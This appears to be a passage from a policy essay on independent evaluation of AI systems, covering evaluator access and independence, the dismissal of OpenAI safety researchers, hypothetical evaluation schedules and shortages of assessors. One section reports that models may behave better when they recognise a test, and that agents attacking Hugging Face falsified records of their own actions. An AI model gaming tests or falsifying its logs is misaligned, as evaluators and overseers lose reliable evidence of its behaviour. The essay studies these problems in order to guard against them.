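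The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can also request a review at any time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report and argues that it should next time.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get the trust's approval. The reviewers need experience with dangerous capabilities and with the ways tests can mislead. Their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also can't have a relative, partner or housemate at the company.

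These rules could exclude some of the most experienced people. METR has disclosed that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies, though not necessarily at Anthropic.

Under the policy, reviewers see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also say whether the public redactions are reasonable. These are much better terms than Jurkovic and colleagues had in October, when Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether.

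### Pledges to let evaluators in

Leading developers promised outside evaluators more access in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Anthropic said it would place evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access." The same month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices.

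Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic and promotes its tools to companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio. It wrote that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but a buyer should give more weight to findings from METR, which takes no payment from AI companies. METR does accept free access and computing credits, and used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation.

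On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information.

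Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow assignments and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the access isn't what Altman promised.

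The missing access matters more for some claims than for others. To look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, Transluce mainly needs the models, the tests and the people who wrote the tests. An assessor checking whether managers had ignored a warning would need the company's internal messages and employees who felt free to talk.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The question of whether employees feel free to talk became public in October, when OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In its full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the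 three described, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property.

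Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the details of its findings. Korbak also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about five weeks later, which counts against that fear, but Korbak said the terms confirmed that Altman had promised too much.

The dismissals could make evidence from outside evaluators worse even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The Hugging Face investigators relied on nine OpenAI researchers to explain the data, and employees who don't know what they are allowed to discuss will probably say less. OpenAI and its assessors could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, on what staff may discuss and whom they can ask when unsure.

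### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator may be independent, have all the access it wants and still get a misleading result, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The effect on a clean result is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of ordinary tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers then see it misbehave at a rate of only $p(1-r)$, so the earlier formula for the number of clean trials becomes

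$$n \approx \frac{3}{p(1-r)}$$

For a true rate of 1%, the number of tests needed rises from about 300 to 3,000 if the model recognises nine in ten of them, and no number is enough if it recognises them all.

Testers rarely know *r*. They can look in the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this unstated recognition may be more common than the company believes.

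Training a model on a test has a similar effect, and this problem undermined SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator who can't see the training data may not find out that it happened.

This mostly weakens good results, although a model that thinks a scenario is fictional might also do things in a test that it wouldn't do for real. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that there is now pretty strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But a model that has learned what testers reward can make a test useless without having any such goal.

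The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they knew a program would score them. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions, so many looked for ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The entries they found were all small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Evaluators who rely on an agent's own records should therefore compare them with logs on a server that the agent can't reach.

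Evaluators inside a company have more ways around the problem than those who receive a finished model for a few days. They can search the training data for material that resembles their tests and study what the model does in ordinary work, which looks less like a test. Apollo will do some of this at OpenAI. It will examine training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems have already flagged, to judge whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect this.

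## A schedule worked through for three systems, and the assessors it would need

A schedule is only useful if there are enough assessors to carry it out, and evaluators such as Apollo can work inside only a few companies at a time. The schedule below covers a hospital's tool for summarising clinical letters, a retailer's agent that issues refunds, and a frontier model that its developer uses only for research. All figures for these systems are hypothetical. The tiers follow Srivastava's rules, and the intervals come from the earlier formulas for the cheapest interval and the safety margin.

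| | Letter summariser | Refund agent | In-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | T2 | T3 | T1, and the top tier for capability |
| Full evaluation | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every 3 months |
| Triggers | New model or prompt; new type of patient or letter; clinicians' checking time falls by a third; a missed allergy | New model, tool or payment route; refunds 50% above a normal week; one successful attack with hidden instructions | Effective compute doubles; new permissions; an unexpected ability; an agent gets around a safeguard |
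| Outside evidence accepted | Shared audit of accuracy on the same version; SOC 2 Type 2 report on security | Latest quarterly AIUC-1 results for the same version; red-team report on the refund limit | Yearly outside audit of security and governance; findings of embedded evaluators |
| Checks the user still runs | 60 summaries a week against the original letters; planted errors every 3 months | Refunds against returned goods every month; 300 attacks after each change of model | Daily review of logs on a separate server; safeguard tests every month |

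### The letter summariser

The hospital receives 1,500 letters a week, and the tool summarises each one for a clinician who will see the patient about two weeks later. A summary that leaves out an allergy or a suspected tumour could do serious harm, so the tool is in consequence class 3. The main safeguard is that clinicians compare the summary with the letter. The hospital decided in advance that clinicians must catch at least 85% of errors, then planted 60 errors in their normal workload. They caught 57. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 86%, which meets the target and puts the tool in T2.

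A full evaluation takes six person-weeks and costs $24,000. Faults arise once every two years on average, and an unnoticed fault does $384,000 of harm a year, so the cheapest interval is six months. This is almost the same as T2's 180-day limit on authorisations.

The first authorisation has to be shorter, because under Srivastava's rules an authorisation can't outlast the evidence it depends on. The hospital relies on a shared audit that expires six months after its tests, and those tests are already two months old, so this authorisation ends after four months.

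Suppose the hospital then starts using the summaries to sort referrals by urgency, and no clinician reads the letter first. The model is the same and the audit of its accuracy still holds, but the safeguard that was tested, a clinician reading the letter, is gone. The tool moves to T1, where an authorisation lasts at most 90 days. Clinicians had been catching 95% of errors, so 20 times as many errors now affect patients. The cheapest interval is divided by the square root of 20, which shortens it from six months to about 41 days.

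### The refund agent

The agent handles 4,000 requests a week and can refund up to $200 to the card that paid. The retailer can absorb a wrong refund, so the consequence class is 2. A server enforces the limit, and 300 attempts to exceed it all failed, which puts the agent in T3. That tier allows six months between retests. But customers keep inventing new tricks, so faults arise twice a year. If an evaluation and an unnoticed fault each cost what they do at the hospital, the cheapest interval is three months. The retailer should use the shorter of the two intervals.

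A fraud filter and a team of reviewers also look for suspicious requests. Suppose tests show that the filter misses 10% of fraudulent requests and the reviewers miss 20%. If they failed independently, 2% would get past both. But the same convincing story could fool both, so Srivastava would have the retailer assume that up to 10% get through until it has tested the two together.

The retailer also has to check the steps the agent took, because the agent can issue a correct refund and still break a rule along the way, for example by opening another customer's account.

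Suppose the retailer lets the agent send refunds to a card other than the one used to pay. A thief could collect the money, and the retailer might never get it back. If the retailer treats irreversible harm as class 3, as suggested earlier, the agent moves to T1 until tests show that the safeguards work for these refunds, and then to T2. The old red-team report covered only refunds to the original card, so the retailer has to reject it as evidence that the safeguards work for the new ones. If the harm from an unnoticed fault quadruples, the cheapest interval falls to about six weeks.

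### The in-house model

The developer's most capable model can edit code and start training runs. It could do class 4 harm before anyone noticed, so its use puts it in T1 as well. The developer has measured a fourfold safety margin and expects effective compute to grow sixteenfold in a year, which would use up the margin in six months. Tests take one month and stronger safeguards take two, so the longest safe interval is three months. Effective compute should double in that time, so a doubling triggers an evaluation if it happens sooner.

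No certificate can replace these tests, because nobody outside the company has the model. Srivastava's rules still require some evidence from people other than the team that built or runs the model. The person who approves its use also can't be its owner or the head of its evaluation.

If the developer puts the stronger safeguards in place before it needs them, the longest safe interval rises to five months. If an independent team also verifies them, and monitoring can stop the model before it does harm, the model moves to T2. The developer has to retest the safeguards every quarter, but if progress became twice as fast, it would still have two months between evaluations, while the original schedule would leave none.

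### How many assessors this takes

The number of full-time assessors is

$$\text{assessors} = \frac{\text{systems} \times \text{assessments a year} \times \text{person-weeks per assessment}}{\text{working weeks a year}}$$

Suppose each assessor works 44 weeks a year. Assessing five frontier developers twice a year, at 40 person-weeks per assessment, takes 400 person-weeks. Assessing 200 other systems once a year, at six person-weeks per assessment, takes another 1,200. The total of 1,600 person-weeks requires about 36 assessors. Assessing the 200 systems twice a year raises this to about 64, while assessing the five developers four times a year instead raises it only to about 45.

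The schedule in the table is more demanding. If the 200 systems are 100 letter summarisers and 100 refund agents, the summarisers take 1,200 person-weeks a year and the refund agents take 2,400. The five developers take another 800, which brings the total to 4,400 person-weeks, or 100 assessors. More than half of the assessors would be examining refund agents, which are in the lowest of the three tiers.

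If each of the 200 systems also had one triggered reassessment a year that took two person-weeks, the schedule would need nine more people. Demand for assessors is also uneven. The five developers need 18 assessors on average, but they would need 50 if all five wanted a four-week evaluation in the same month.

### Two shortages

The EU's shortage of notified bodies for medical devices lasted well beyond the first deadline. In March 2023 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) counted 21,376 certificates still valid under the old rules, of which about 17,100 would expire in 2024. The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission proposal* reports that the EU extended the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. The extension was meant only for safe devices whose makers had already begun switching to the new rules. Even so, some devices can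 stay on sale for more than four extra years before anyone checks them against those tougher rules.

The queue has kept growing. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports that members of this association of notified bodies had received 25,978 applications under the new rules and issued 13,953 certificates by the end of 2025. The gap between the two was 12,025, up from 11,252 a year earlier, although two new members may account for part of the rise. Clearing it would take nearly three years at the 2025 pace, or less if the bodies refuse some applications or manufacturers withdraw them.

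More assessors would have solved only part of this. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 58% of certification time is spent with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. The most common reason for refusing an application was incompleteness.

People disagree about whether the American defence department's CMMC programme had a shortage of assessors. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that 92 firms were approved to certify contractors in December 2025 and that there were 633 certified assessors. The department had no documented plan for a shortage and expected to rely on waivers, which GAO said would not fix the cause. ExecutiveGov later counted 103 firms, which is nearly 800 contractors per firm if there are 80,000 contractors, the figure critics often mention. In *CMMC is (Not)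 Cancelled*, Chris Camejo of the consultancy TrustedSec describes backlogs of several months and assessors who can charge whatever they want.

Summit 7's *Are there really too few CMMC assessors* (2026), from a company that sells compliance services to contractors, argues the opposite. One firm can run several teams, the department expected demand to peak at 16,610 certificates a year, and many contractors aren't ready for an assessment. Summit 7 estimates that assessors could have completed 433 assessments in July 2026, when they awarded only 207 certificates. But this assumes that each team completes two a month. At one a month, capacity would have been about 216, nearly all of it in use. Both sides could be partly right, since a rush to meet a deadline can create queues at some firms while others have free time.

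More than half of those who answered the department's request for comments supported its decision to suspend most outside assessments, according to SC Media. The pause put contractors back on self-assessment. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubt their own scores, which are at a record high. Camejo describes a contractor, LOGZONE, that paid $507,144 in June to settle a case over missing security measures. Government assessors had given it a score of −170 on a scale from −203 to 110.

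A pause can also make the shortage worse. Summit 7 says it has begun to hear of firms laying off assessors, who may not be available if the department brings the requirement back.

Approving assessors after too few checks is also risky. Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* reports that the department's auditors found that four firms had been approved without confirmation that their quality leads held the required certifications.

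### The size and funding of AI evaluators

No American authority yet licenses AI evaluators, so there is no official headcount to compare with the 18 assessors that the five developers would need. California's register of auditors should eventually provide a partial count. For now, much of the published work on frontier models comes from a few groups, especially METR.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes many assessors as small and their philanthropic funding as unpredictable and insufficient. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers large donations for nonprofits. Governments can spend more; Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI institute an initial £100 million in 2023. Both figures are now old, and neither shows how many evaluations an organisation can do in a year.

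Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay about 0.05% of their AI capital spending into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. Five companies paying $10 million each would raise $50 million. If an assessor cost $400,000 a year, including computing, that would pay for 125 assessors, more than the whole schedule needs.

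Finding those people would probably be harder than paying them. A CMMC lead assessor needs at least five years of cybersecurity experience, and few people have spent that long testing frontier models.

### What to do when there are too few

The table starts from the schedule that needs 100 assessors and makes one change at a time.

| Response | Assumed change | Assessors saved | What it gives up |
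|---|---|---|---|
| Longer intervals for low tiers | Refund agents assessed every 6 months | 27 | A fault lasts 3 months on average instead of 1.5 |
| Shared evidence | The 100 hospitals use four products and share an audit of each, with one person-week of local checks per hospital each time | 22 | One missed fault affects about 25 hospitals |
| Automated tests | Each assessment of the 200 systems takes four person-weeks instead of six | 27 | Problems that nobody wrote a test for |
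| Public list of overdue systems | None | 0 | Some companies' reputations, and secrecy about which systems lack a recent check |

The first three together would cut the requirement to about 42 assessors without touching the frontier models' schedule.

Longer intervals are the easiest change to make. They would raise each retailer's yearly cost of evaluations and faults from $192,000 to $240,000, which seems a fair price if the frontier models would otherwise lack assessors. This holds only if the agents are in the right tier, so some random audits have to continue.

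Evidence is worth sharing when it supports a claim that is the same for every user. The defence department is extending this approach to its contractors' business systems. According to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* (2026), a September memo tells the department to accept certification by an independent accounting firm instead of reviewing the systems separately. For the letter summariser, hospitals should share the accuracy tests first and keep the planted-error tests local, because those tests measure each hospital's own clinicians.

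Automating assessments saves as much time as doing them less often, but its value is easier to overrate. McGraw writes in *AI penetration testing cannot replace independent cybersecurity assurance* that the CMMC suspension has revived interest in using AI to run simulated attacks as a faster, cheaper alternative to independent assessment. A program can repeat thousands of known attacks overnight, but if the supplier chooses and runs the program, the result is the supplier's own claim about its product. An outside assessor should control the tests and spend some of the saved time on unscripted ones.

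A public list of overdue systems prevents a backlog from turning into a longer interval between assessments that nobody chose, though it doesn't reduce the work. The EU and the defence department changed the rules for whole classes of companies, so outsiders could no longer tell which ones would have missed the original date. A list would keep that date and record how late each system is and whether the company or the assessor caused the delay. Attackers could use the list to pick targets, so it should not name the safeguards that lack a recent test.

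The list also needs a rule for what an overdue system may do. Under Srivastava's rules an expired authorisation no longer counts, so the system has to stop or get a new authorisation with tighter limits. The refund agent, for instance, could continue with a limit of $50 instead of $200 until an assessor is free.
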